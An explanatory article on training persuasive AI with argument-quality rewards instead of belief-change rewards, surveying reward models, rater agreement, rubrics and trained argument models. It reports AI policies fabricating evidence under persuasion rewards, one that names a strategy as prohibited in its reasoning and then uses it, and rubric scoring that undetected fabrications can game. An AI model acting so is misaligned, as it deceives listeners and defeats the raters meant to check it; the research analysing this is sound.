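# Rewarding persuasive AI for argument quality as judged by third-party evaluators

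## Training an AI to change minds, and why the reward is disputed

A persuasive AI is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that someone has instructed or trained to change what people believe or do. Researchers have used such systems to talk people out of conspiracy theories, shift their voting preferences, sell them things and raise money for charity. Whoever trains one needs a way to score its attempts. The obvious score is how far the listener moves towards the position the AI is arguing for. A rival proposal is to have third-party raters, either people or other language models, score how good the argument is, regardless of what the listener ends up believing.

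The choice of reward matters more as the systems improve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI already beats elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers at shifting attitudes in text conversations.

### How a model learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reply, the reply gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Researchers call the score the reward and the model being trained the policy. Because the reward is the only feedback the policy gets, training reinforces high-scoring replies even when they scored well for a bad reason.

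Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a set of human judgements once and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them and do the scoring. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard process. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, gather data on what people prefer, fit a reward model to it, and then run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. Lambert describes the score as at best a proxy for what the developer wants, which makes the process prone to over-optimisation, meaning that past some point the language model gets better scores without getting better at the task. When it does this by exploiting errors in the measurement, researchers call it reward hacking.

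Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy's parameters. The policy drafts n replies to the same message, the reward model scores them all, and the system sends the one with the highest score. A statistical survey that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that this needs no extra training of the policy and works with almost any model. The method carries the same risk as training, because if the reward model has a blind spot, a larger n gives the system more chances to draft a reply that exploits it.

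### An effect reward with human listeners

An effect reward rises with the change in the listener's belief or behaviour. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built one from conversations with real people. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to argue for a particular stance, and then rated their agreement again. The three experiments included 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion, in percentage points, between people who had the conversation and a control group who did not.

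The researchers built the reward model by training a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations, all with GPT-4o, to predict belief change at each turn from the dialogue so far. They then used the reward model for best-of-n sampling. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the listener saw only the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

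Using a reward model to choose among draft replies added 2.32 percentage points to a baseline effect of 7.3, or nearly a third, for the open-source models, a small and a large version of Meta's Llama. Training the same models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues added only 0.26 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 gained less from the reward model, about 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models draft similar replies, so the reward model has less to choose between.

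Part of what made conversations persuasive was their information density, meaning the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation. Each model worked from one of eight prompts, which included storytelling and moral appeals, and the most effective of them told the model to supply facts and evidence. Across the prompts, each additional claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model pushed the same way: it added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open-source models. At 0.30 points apiece, though, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model was probably favouring other things as well. (The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not carry over to this case.)

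Hackenburg and colleagues also measured accuracy, using a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset. Reward-model selection slightly lowered the share of accurate claims in the open-source models, by 2.22 percentage points. Inaccurate claims were more common in the conversations the researchers picked out because their combination of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training should have been the most persuasive. In these, the AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6, and the fact-checker rated 30.0% of them inaccurate, against an average of 16.0%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one. The reward model was only one of several factors in those conversations, so the whole increase can't be attributed to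 it.

The evidence in the same paper mostly suggests that false claims did not make the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but it became no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, within the noise). Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the analysis held the total number of claims fixed. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims. But the reward contained no term for accuracy, so it did not penalize the model for inaccurate claims.

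### What happens when the policy itself trains on the effect

Best-of-n sampling has a fairly mild effect because it only chooses among replies the policy would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write new kinds of replies. The published examples mostly replace the human listener with a second language model, which is cheap and not subject to fatigue. Han, Liu and You (2026) trained a small persuader this way in *ToMAP*. Their reward is the change in the AI listener's agreement over a turn, and a positive change is divided by the largest increase that was possible. A move from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore earns 0.5, and so does a move from 0.8 to 0.9.

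*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a reward affects arguments, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model being trained played the prosecutor, and an AI juror reported its probability of convicting. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small term for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could treat any evidential claim without a basis in that list as a fabrication. A separate AI auditor counted the fabrications.

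After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, which began at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of the two main policies had raised its average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. It also fabricated more in two quite different settings it had never trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

There are two possible explanations for why this happened here, when instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive to human listeners. Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, false information and coercive pressure were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger belief shift in their juror, so fabrication may work better on that model than on people. Or a policy may learn which fabrications work from 100 steps of feedback, which a model given only a one-line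 instruction to make things up doesn't get. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, which matters more for the dispute about rewards because it means that honest and dishonest strategies were both rewarded, with no distinction between them.

### The objection

Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace its old bridge, and a resident rates her support for the plan at 40 out of 100. One reply directs her to the inspection report, which found corrosion in two of the six supports, and compares twenty years of repairs with the price of a new bridge. Another falsely claims that all her neighbours have signed the petition and are wondering why she hasn't. If either reply would raise her rating to 55, an effect reward gives each of them 15.

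That is the whole objection in its simplest form: the reward pays as much for a trick as for a good reason, provided the trick works as well. Training then drifts towards whichever is easier to find, and there's some reason to expect that to be the trick. The first reply depends on facts about this bridge. The second would do for any bridge, or for a school or a bypass. (Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative, but hardly anyone would defend the petition line.)

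Experimental evidence weakens one decent defence of effect rewards, which is that if listeners judge arguments well, tricks will mostly fail, and a reward that tracks belief change will weed them out on its own. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These are correlations among online survey participants, and they concern only factual accuracy. Listeners might be better at noticing a bad inference than a false statistic, but they can't penalise a false statistic they don't detect.

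Wei and colleagues also tried keeping the effect reward while forbidding the tricks. Giving the policy a list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies helped at first, but the benefit faded as training went on. The policy would label a strategy as prohibited in its written reasoning, then use it in its argument anyway. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked much better and cut their number by more than half. However, the policies also gained far less persuasive power, and distortions such as fabrication proved harder to remove than coercion. Such a penalty covers only the tricks on the list, so the policy is still rewarded for any other strategy that moves the listener.

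### The proposal

A quality reward drops the listener's belief altogether and rises with raters' scores for the argument. In notation, the proposal is to make this replacement:

effect reward: R = b₁ − b₀  →  quality reward: R = q(c, a)

Here b₀ and b₁ are the listener's belief before and after the argument, a is the argument, c is the conversation it belongs to, and q is the rater's score. The right-hand side does not include the listener's belief. In the bridge example, a rater who checked the petition claim could give the second reply a low score even though it changed the resident's belief just as much. The rater should score something like soundness, loosely meaning that the premises deserve acceptance and support the conclusion. As with the effect reward, a reward model can replace the raters once they have supplied enough scores.

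Supporters of such a change sometimes call it process-based, which for a quality reward means that raters score the argument and not its result, whether after every turn or once per conversation. Machine-learning researchers often use "process reward" differently, for any reward that arrives step by step instead of once at the end. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it in this sense in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. After each turn they ask an AI listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. They average the answers into a number B, from −1 to 1, and the policy's process reward for the turn is half the change in B. When these rewards are added up over a conversation, the intermediate values cancel, leaving half the difference between B at the end and B at the start. The process reward is therefore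 an effect reward spread over the turns, and their system adds a separate reward when the conversation finishes.

Removing b from the formula is easy, but it's less clear whether the policy would then learn to give good reasons or only to win over raters instead of listeners. The hope is that an AI with this reward would look for good reasons and offer them, and would gain nothing from a trick that works on the listener. But raters read the argument too, and a confident tone or an impressive-looking statistic can earn a high score from a rater who doesn't check it. The policy would then have as much to gain from learning what impresses raters as it previously had from learning what moves listeners.

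## How raters' judgements become a reward

To produce the score q in a quality reward, someone has to choose the criteria and the raters, decide what the raters see, collect their answers and combine them into a single number for the training algorithm. Any of these steps can change which argument wins, and some can bring the listener's belief back into a formula meant to exclude it.

### Choosing the criteria

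Most research on scoring arguments automatically builds on a taxonomy from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues' *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017). They surveyed theories of argument going back to Aristotle and arrived at fifteen dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions (cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness), and eleven narrower ones under those three.

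Cogency is the logical dimension of argument quality. A cogent argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to make it rational to draw that conclusion. "Acceptable" means rationally worthy of belief. Theorists prefer it to "true" because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. Cogency is therefore very close to soundness in the loose sense.

An effective argument persuades its target audience or strengthens their existing agreement. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, an appropriate style and a sensible order all contribute to effectiveness. A reasonable argument helps to settle the wider dispute in a way the audience can accept, and it rebuts the objections that the arguer could have anticipated.

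In the bridge example, the reply about the inspection report has acceptable and relevant premises, but corrosion in two of six supports may not be sufficient to justify a whole new bridge. The reply would score higher on reasonableness if it also explained why the town can't just repair those two supports. The false claim about the petition fails on cogency because the premise is untrue and would be weak support even if it were true. It could still score very well on effectiveness if the resident cares what her neighbours think.

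Including effectiveness in the score brings back a reward for persuasion, because a rater who scores effectiveness is guessing how far the listener's belief will move (b₁ − b₀). If cogency and effectiveness each make up half of the score, half of the quality reward is an effect reward based on the rater's guess instead of a measurement.

Dropping effectiveness entirely would also drop clarity and order, though, and a listener can't weigh a reason she can't follow. A designer could keep those two as separate criteria and leave out the rest. Reasonableness is defined partly by whether the audience accepts the arguments and the way the arguer states them, so the designer should remove that part and keep the rebuttal of objections.

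Even then, raters may not keep the criteria apart. Three experts scored 304 texts from online debate sites on all fifteen dimensions, and Wachsmuth and colleagues found that cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, nearly as strongly as cogency did with one of its own components, sufficiency (0.84). Cogent arguments may tend to persuade, or raters may form a general impression that affects every score. If raters do the latter, a designer who asks only about cogency will get scores that also reflect a good deal of perceived effectiveness. These are correlations between ratings, so they can't show whether anyone was persuaded.

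### Wording the question

The best-known ratings of argument quality come from IBM, which collected them while working on Project Debater, a system that debated people live. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) gathered 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters, for and against 71 propositions such as abolishing capital punishment. Ten crowd workers judged each argument by answering yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech on that side, regardless of their own opinion.

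The last clause should stop raters from marking down arguments for conclusions they reject, but the friend's speech is presumably still meant to persuade. The question came from an earlier IBM project, described in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019). The project's guidelines told raters to imagine the argument in a "persuasive speech", which the researchers expected would lead them to favour efficient phrasing and mark down typos.

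One argument for banning payday loans got the top score of 1 and reads, in full, "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt". It would make a good line in a speech, but it offers no evidence, and raters did not have to check what the interest rates were. Gretz and colleagues later had three experts score 100 of the arguments on ten dimensions of the taxonomy. The best and worst fifths differed most on whether the argument helped to settle the issue (0.72 points on a three-point scale) and on effectiveness (0.64). This fits the wording of the question raters were asked, although the experts did not score every dimension.

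Smaller changes of wording matter too. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) simplified the expert definitions for undergraduate raters. They changed the definition of an acceptable premise from one "worthy of being believed" to a reason that "could be true". A student following this definition should accept the resident's false claim that all the neighbours signed the petition, because they could have. The expert version isn't much stricter in practice, because it also lets raters accept a premise they see no reason to doubt. A designer who wants fabricated evidence to fail has to ask raters something closer to "did you find support for this?"

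### Choosing raters, and how far they agree

Researchers measure agreement between raters with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The IBM raters averaged a kappa of 0.12 on quality. They reached 0.83 when identifying which side an argument was on, so they were evidently reading the arguments.

Averaging helps. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten votes into two sets of five and computed a score from each, the two scores correlated at 0.42. (The usual correction for doubling the number of raters would put the reliability of the full ten-vote score at about 0.59.)

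It's less clear how much expertise and better instructions help. In a pilot, seven of the researchers who developed the 2017 taxonomy rated twenty comments using a first version of their guidelines, and their alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. After they discussed their differences and rewrote the guidelines, three of them rated the main collection, and the pair who agreed most reached 0.44 on cogency and 0.51 on overall quality. But the three raters who agreed most in the pilot had already reached between 0.23 and 0.60, so much of the apparent gain may come from comparing fewer people.

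Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared those three experts' ratings with students' ratings of the same arguments. Across all dimensions, alpha was 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for the students, but it fell to 0.25 when the researchers pooled the two groups. (The students' figure is somewhat inflated because, where an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best.) If the disagreement were only random error, pooling shouldn't lower alpha much, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

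Raters don't find it easier to agree when they judge persuasiveness instead of quality. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates picked which legal argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time.

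If the disagreement is noise, a designer should hire more raters and average their scores. But *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) argues that several assessments of the same argument can be valid, with no single correct score to recover. In that case it matters a great deal who the raters are, and the field has mostly not kept track. Of the 103 datasets the paper reviews, only 24 include the individual ratings, and only five had raters chosen to balance some characteristic, such as political ideology. For 45, the review found no information about the raters' backgrounds.

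I suspect most designers would say both readings are partly true. But sometimes one rater in ten disagrees because she knows that a statistic is false, and averaging handles this third case badly for a quality reward.

An average of ten votes buries hers, and adding more raters won't help unless they know what she knows.

### Language models as raters

Language models are attractive for scoring the thousands of drafts a training run produces because they are cheap. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) argue that asking a model for a score isn't enough, because the model lacks information about what matters in the setting. They would give it the goal of the argument, the audience and the definition of quality to apply. To judge premises, it would also need a source to check them against. Their article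 is a position paper, and they concede that tuning a model specifically for arguments might not beat general tuning. Describing the audience to the rater makes sense for judging clarity, but it also encourages the rater to predict what will persuade that audience.

AI raters are consistent. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both long superseded, several times on the same arguments and got alphas between 0.73 and 0.99. But repeated runs of one model are not much like ratings from different people, and a model can make the same mistake every time. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts about sufficiency, even on arguments where the experts were unanimous. Small changes to the prompt, such as asking for a justification, could shift the scores noticeably.

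Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested twelve newer open-weight models on 13,952 comparisons that crowd workers had made. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, agreed with the workers with a kappa of 0.493, and its rankings correlated with theirs at between 0.33 and 0.48. Only one worker had judged each pair, so nobody knows how well two workers would have agreed, or how close the model comes to that level.

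In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three AI raters' scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average score of three human raters. These figures may understate the agreement, because the human scores clustered near the top of the scale and left little variation to correlate with. Agreement also seems to depend on the type of criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five AI raters with three people on answers to cultural questions. On task quality, the correlation between AI and human raters was 88% of the correlation between people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66%. Agreement within a panel of AI raters can therefore overstate how well the panel matches people.

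Other evidence favours AI raters. For *BriefMe* (2025), a set of legal writing tasks, researchers had the ratings themselves graded, and those from OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher than the human assessors' ratings. It scored 4.6 against their 2.4 to 4.2 on the task of summarising arguments, and 4.9 against their 3.1 to 4.3 on the task of completing them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI rater chose the same argument as the human majority in 72% of pairs, slightly better than the human raters, about 65% of whom sided with the majority on average. This comparison is fairer than one with the 56% agreement between individual people, because a majority is easier to match than one person.

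### What the raters see

A rater who sees one message can judge its reasoning if the message makes sense on its own, but often it doesn't. Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, rebuilt the model that IBM had trained on its own ratings. Many of the sentences on which the two models differed most were hard to interpret without their context.

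A rater who sees the whole dialogue can notice when the AI contradicts itself or ignores an objection the listener raised. But the rater can also see from the listener's replies whether she was persuaded, and may think better of an argument because she says it convinced her. A simple precaution is to show the conversation only up to the message being rated.

Unless raters have access to sources, they can judge only whether an argument's premises are plausible, so "acceptable premises" can't mean checked ones. IBM's raters worked from the topic and a sentence or two of argument. The Old Bailey cases come with a fixed list of evidence, but a conversation about bridges or payday loans does not, so someone has to search for it. Hackenburg and colleagues' automated fact-checker suggests that a language model could do much of this, though it would require a search for every claim in every draft.

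The designer must also decide whether to tell raters that the AI was assigned a side. Suppose the AI is told to argue for a new bridge and doesn't mention that a repair would be cheaper. A rater who thinks the message is neutral advice has no particular reason to look for an omission. A rater who knows about the assignment might look for one, or might excuse it as normal advocacy, so the designer should specify in the rating instructions whether omissions count against the message.

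Raters may also favour the side they agree with. To limit this, Gretz and colleagues compared only arguments on the same side of the same topic when they tested their scores, and the law graduates did the same. This is fairer to unpopular positions. But if the reward only ranks arguments within a side, the best case for a bad conclusion gets as high a reward as the best case for a good one, and the policy gets no signal that its side is weaker.

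### Combining votes and comparisons

The simplest way to turn yes-or-no votes into a score is to take the share of raters who said yes. Gretz and colleagues preferred a weighted average, in which each vote counts in proportion to the rater's average kappa with other raters. If three raters have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, and only the first two vote yes, the share is 0.67 and the weighted average is 0.4/0.45, or 0.89.

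Giving the third rater a low weight improves the reward if she was careless, but makes it worse if her weight is low because she checks facts and the others don't. When the weighted and plain averages ranked two arguments differently, new raters preferred the argument with the higher weighted average in 59% of pairs. This supports using the weighting to predict raters' judgements, though those judgements may be wrong.

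Another approach is to show raters two arguments and have them pick the better one. This spares them from inventing a scale, and one rater's "4 out of 5" may be another's 3. The Bradley-Terry model then converts the choices into scores. It gives each argument a positive strength γ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with strength 3 should thus beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. Ocampo and colleagues counted a tie as one win for each argument. Reward models for chatbots commonly use the same formula, with γ = eˢ, where s is the score the model outputs.

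The probabilities depend only on the ratios between strengths, so doubling every γ leaves them unchanged. The scores therefore measure how much better one argument is than the other, but not whether either is good. If both arguments in a pair rest on invented evidence, one of them still wins. Partly for this reason, Wachsmuth and colleagues recommended in 2024 that absolute and relative scoring be combined, with hard requirements such as acceptable premises in the absolute part.

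### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric is an absolute method. It lists criteria with weights, and a rater marks each as met or not met. Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

R = (sum of positive weights met + sum of absolute negative weights avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

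The result always lies between 0 and 1. Two arguments for replacing the bridge serve as a hypothetical example. Argument A cites the real inspection report and answers the main objection, cost, but doesn't establish that repairs would fail. Argument B ignores the cost and cites an engineering survey predicting collapse within five years. The AI made up this survey, which would settle the matter if it were real.

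| Criterion | Weight | A | B, fabrication caught | B, fabrication missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable premises | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers the main objection | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fabricated evidence | −4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Score | | 11/14 | 5/14 | 12/14 |

A wins comfortably if the rater catches the fabrication. If the rater misses it and accepts the premises, B wins. The invented survey affects two criteria, so B gains 7 points from that single mistake.

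A heavier penalty doesn't fix this. With a penalty of size w, A scores (7 + w)/(10 + w) and an undetected B scores (8 + w)/(10 + w), so B stays ahead however large w is. The designer can instead rely on the average over many ratings. If the rater misses the fabrication with probability p, B's expected score is (5 + 7p)/14, which exceeds A's 11/14 only when p is above 6/7. Even a fairly poor fact-checker would give the honest argument a higher average score in this case, as long as the policy can't learn which fabrications the rater misses.

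The weights can also score a reply with fabricated evidence above an empty one, even when the rater catches the fabrication. An empty reply scores 4/14 because it contains no fabricated evidence, while B scores 5/14 when caught. Any fabrication penalty above 5 would reverse this order.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often AI raters make such mistakes by comparing several with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical and scientific answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, it wrongly marked 19.8% of criteria as met and only 4.4% as not met, so most of its errors there raised the score. When a criterion describes a fault such as fabrication, a rater inflates the score by failing to mark it as met. The study's rubrics had only positive weights,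 so its figures don't measure how often AI raters overlook a fault.

### Training on the scores

A designer can put the AI rater directly into the training loop, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, or train a reward model on ratings collected beforehand. IBM's model was trained the second way, although IBM built it to assess arguments and not to train a policy. Gretz and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict the crowd's scores. On topics outside its training data, its predictions correlated with the weighted scores at 0.52, compared with 0.21 for argument length alone.

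IBM closed public access to the model in May 2024, so Zelch and colleagues rebuilt it from the published data. Their version correlates with the human scores at about 0.53, and with the original model's output at 0.90 on some 1,100 sentences from debate sites. The method is therefore repeatable, but the rebuilt model matches the original model much more closely than it matches the human scores, though this comparison is only indicative because the two figures come from different texts. They also trained a version on scores calculated from the same votes with a different formula, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. This version rated nearly every sentence lower than IBM's model had, by 0.34 on average.

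Small differences between scores matter most for training, since drafts of the same reply tend to be similar, but small differences are also the least reliable. When two IBM arguments had weighted scores within 0.25 of each other, new raters preferred the higher-scoring one in only 66% of pairs. When the gap was above 0.75, they preferred it in every pair. Both figures exclude pairs on which the new raters were too divided.

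The training algorithm can magnify these small gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several replies to the same prompt and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its original form, GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by dividing its difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group containing only A and B, the higher-scoring reply therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap between them. A rater who catches the fabrication scores A 6/14 above B, and a rater who misses it scores B only 1/14 above A, but the push towards the higher-scoring reply is equally strong in both cases.

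## Models that have been trained on argument-quality scores

Researchers have trained models on signals of argument quality, but mostly for narrower tasks than changing a listener's mind, such as writing one-line arguments or toning down angry forum posts. The training scores come far more often from classifiers, formulas and language models than from people, who mainly judge the results.

### Training against fallacies

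In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024), Mouchel, Paul and colleagues tried to train small language models to avoid fallacies, which are errors in reasoning such as crediting daily vitamins for never having had the flu.

The researchers began with 1,968 short arguments on debate topics, which they assumed to be sound. For each one, ChatGPT wrote four fallacious arguments for the same side, producing 7,872 pairs. The fallacies were of 13 types, in roughly the same proportions as in an existing collection from the web. No rater scored the arguments at this stage, and the original in each pair was treated as better because ChatGPT had been told to make the other one bad.

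The models first learned to copy the good arguments. Preference optimisation then made the better argument in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, which most such methods can do without a separate reward model. Standard methods treat all fallacies alike, so Mouchel and colleagues added a second task, in which the model also has to identify the type of fallacy. They call the combination fallacy-informed preference optimisation, or FIPO, and it minimises

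L = L_preference + λ · L_classification

L is a loss, so training lowers it rather than raising it as it would a reward. The classification term is high when the model mislabels a fallacy or labels a sound argument as fallacious. Mistakes on the most common types add the most to this term, and λ sets the term's weight in L.

GPT-4 then looked for fallacies in 400 new arguments from each model. Compared with models that had only learned to copy, FIPO cut the share of fallacious arguments from 34.5% to 17% for Llama-2 and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters. The best standard method for each model reached 26% for Llama-2 and 27.75% for Mistral. The table splits the rates by type of fallacy, and its last column covers 100 topics from Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of debates that was not in the training data.

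| Share of arguments, before → after | Llama-2, test topics | Mistral, test topics | Llama-2, Debatepedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 27.5% → 7% | 23% → 9.5% | 17% → 18% |
| All other fallacies | 7% → 10% | 9.5% → 10% | 41% → 27% |
| Total | 34.5% → 17% | 32.5% → 19.5% | 58% → 45% |

On the test topics, the whole improvement came from faulty generalisation, which had the largest weight because it was the most common fallacy type in the training data. When the researchers weighted all types equally, Llama-2's rate was 29%, about the same as without the extra task (28%).

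On Debatepedia, by contrast, faulty generalisations were as common as before. The improvement came from other fallacies, mainly irrelevant arguments, which disappeared. Appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%. The model therefore doesn't seem to have learned a general rule against faulty generalisation. A 13-point drop over 100 topics could also partly be chance.

A prompt worked about as well as the training. When the researchers defined fallacies for the untrained models, gave two examples and told them to avoid such errors, the fallacy rates on 100 topics were 21% for Llama-2 and 18% for Mistral. But instructions may not work when a reward encourages the opposite behavior, as Wei and colleagues found.

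All these rates depend on GPT-4's judgement. A majority of crowd workers agreed with its verdict in 95.5% of cases, but this is a fairly easy test to pass because the workers had already seen the verdict. When the researchers classified 200 arguments themselves, they found irrelevance more often than GPT-4 did, which is a reason for caution about the disappearance of irrelevance on Debatepedia.

People also compared the arguments directly, preferring FIPO's in 46% of pairs and the copying model's in 23%. Their instructions mentioned choosing the argument that most clearly addressed the topic and stance, so some of this preference is for clarity. The training arguments were 5 to 20 words long, too short to present much evidence or answer an objection. Nobody measured the arguments' effect on listeners.

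### Making arguments more civil

In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024), Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues trained a model to rewrite inappropriate arguments from online forums. They call an argument inappropriate if it relies on deceptive or excessive emotion, shows no seriousness or openness to discussion, or is hard to understand.

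The 2017 taxonomy places appropriateness under effectiveness, so a designer who removes effectiveness from the reward would also remove appropriateness. But appropriateness covers manipulative emotion, which is one of the main things a quality reward should discourage.

The reward combined two automatic scores:

r = α · similarity + (1 − α) · appropriateness

The first part of the reward compares the rewrite with the original text. The second comes from a classifier trained on human judgements of 2,191 arguments. The reward also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The policy was Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's original LLaMA, and it was trained on about 35,500 arguments that the classifier had marked as inappropriate.

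Fifteen people then judged six sets of rewrites of 225 arguments: one from the untrained model, four from trained versions of it, and one from human writers. The version trained only with a reward for appropriateness came first, with an average rank of 1.89, against 3.18 for the human writers and 4.32 for the untrained model. It also had the highest rating for appropriateness, 3.77 out of 5. But it had the lowest for preserving the original meaning, at 2.65, compared with 3.48 for the human writers and 4.17 for the untrained model.

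Raters noticed that in a few rewrites the model had reversed or neutralised the author's position, sometimes by changing a "not" to an "is" and sometimes by adding counterarguments and concluding that other views were also relevant.

In a persuader, this would be a serious fault, and it is one that an effect reward doesn't encourage, because a policy that abandons its side is unlikely to move anyone towards it. A quality reward has to require explicitly that the argument support the assigned conclusion. Otherwise the policy can earn a high score by being pleasant and noncommittal. (Giving up a position is sometimes the honest thing to do, but a classifier for civility can't tell when.)

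Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to limit the drift by rewarding small edits instead of complete rewrites. Their policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, proposes a list of edits that an author could accept or reject one by one. The reward is

R = α · r_arg + (1 − α) · r_edit

The term r_edit is the share of edits that pass three automatic tests, which check that the sentence keeps its meaning, that it stays fluent, and that the edit resembles how people edit. The term r_arg is the classifier's appropriateness score for the argument after applying only the edits that passed, or zero if none did. An edit that makes an argument more civil by changing its claim adds nothing to either term if it fails the first test. However, a test of overall similarity could miss an added or removed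 "not" because most of the sentence stays the same.

Training raised the share of edits that passed all three tests from 54% to 67%. It barely improved civility in a single round of editing, where the classifier accepted 42% of the edited arguments, compared with 40% before training. The same Llama trained with a reward for appropriateness alone reached 90%. Feeding the policy its own output for 11 rounds raised its acceptance rate from 42% to 66%, but the small changes accumulated. Similarity to the original (1 means identical) fell from 0.74 after the first round to about 0.50.

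Three human raters nevertheless preferred the 11-round version. They compared four versions of 100 arguments for overall quality and ranked it first in 82% of cases. The single-round version was only slightly ahead of the untrained Llama, with an average rank of 2.37 against 2.65. The fourth version came from the 2024 system with similarity and appropriateness weighted equally, a setting that had ranked fourth of six in the earlier study. So the comparison doesn't show that the new method beats the 2024 system's best setting.

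In both studies, the text that readers ranked highest had lost much of the author's meaning. These readers had no stake in whether the author's point survived, and third-party raters of a persuasive AI would be in much the same position. The 2026 study warns of "tone policing", where an automatic standard of civility removes passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing. It also says that inappropriate language makes an argument less persuasive, but neither study tested this on listeners.

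### Rewarding validity, evidence and correct verdicts

A civil argument with no textbook fallacies can still rest on false premises, so some researchers have looked for rewards that depend less on anyone's impression of the text.

A program can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, which is one part of good reasoning. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), a progress report on a project that trains models to analyse arguments, describes rewards based on such checks. The model translates an argument into logical notation, and software tests whether the inference is valid and every premise is relevant to it.

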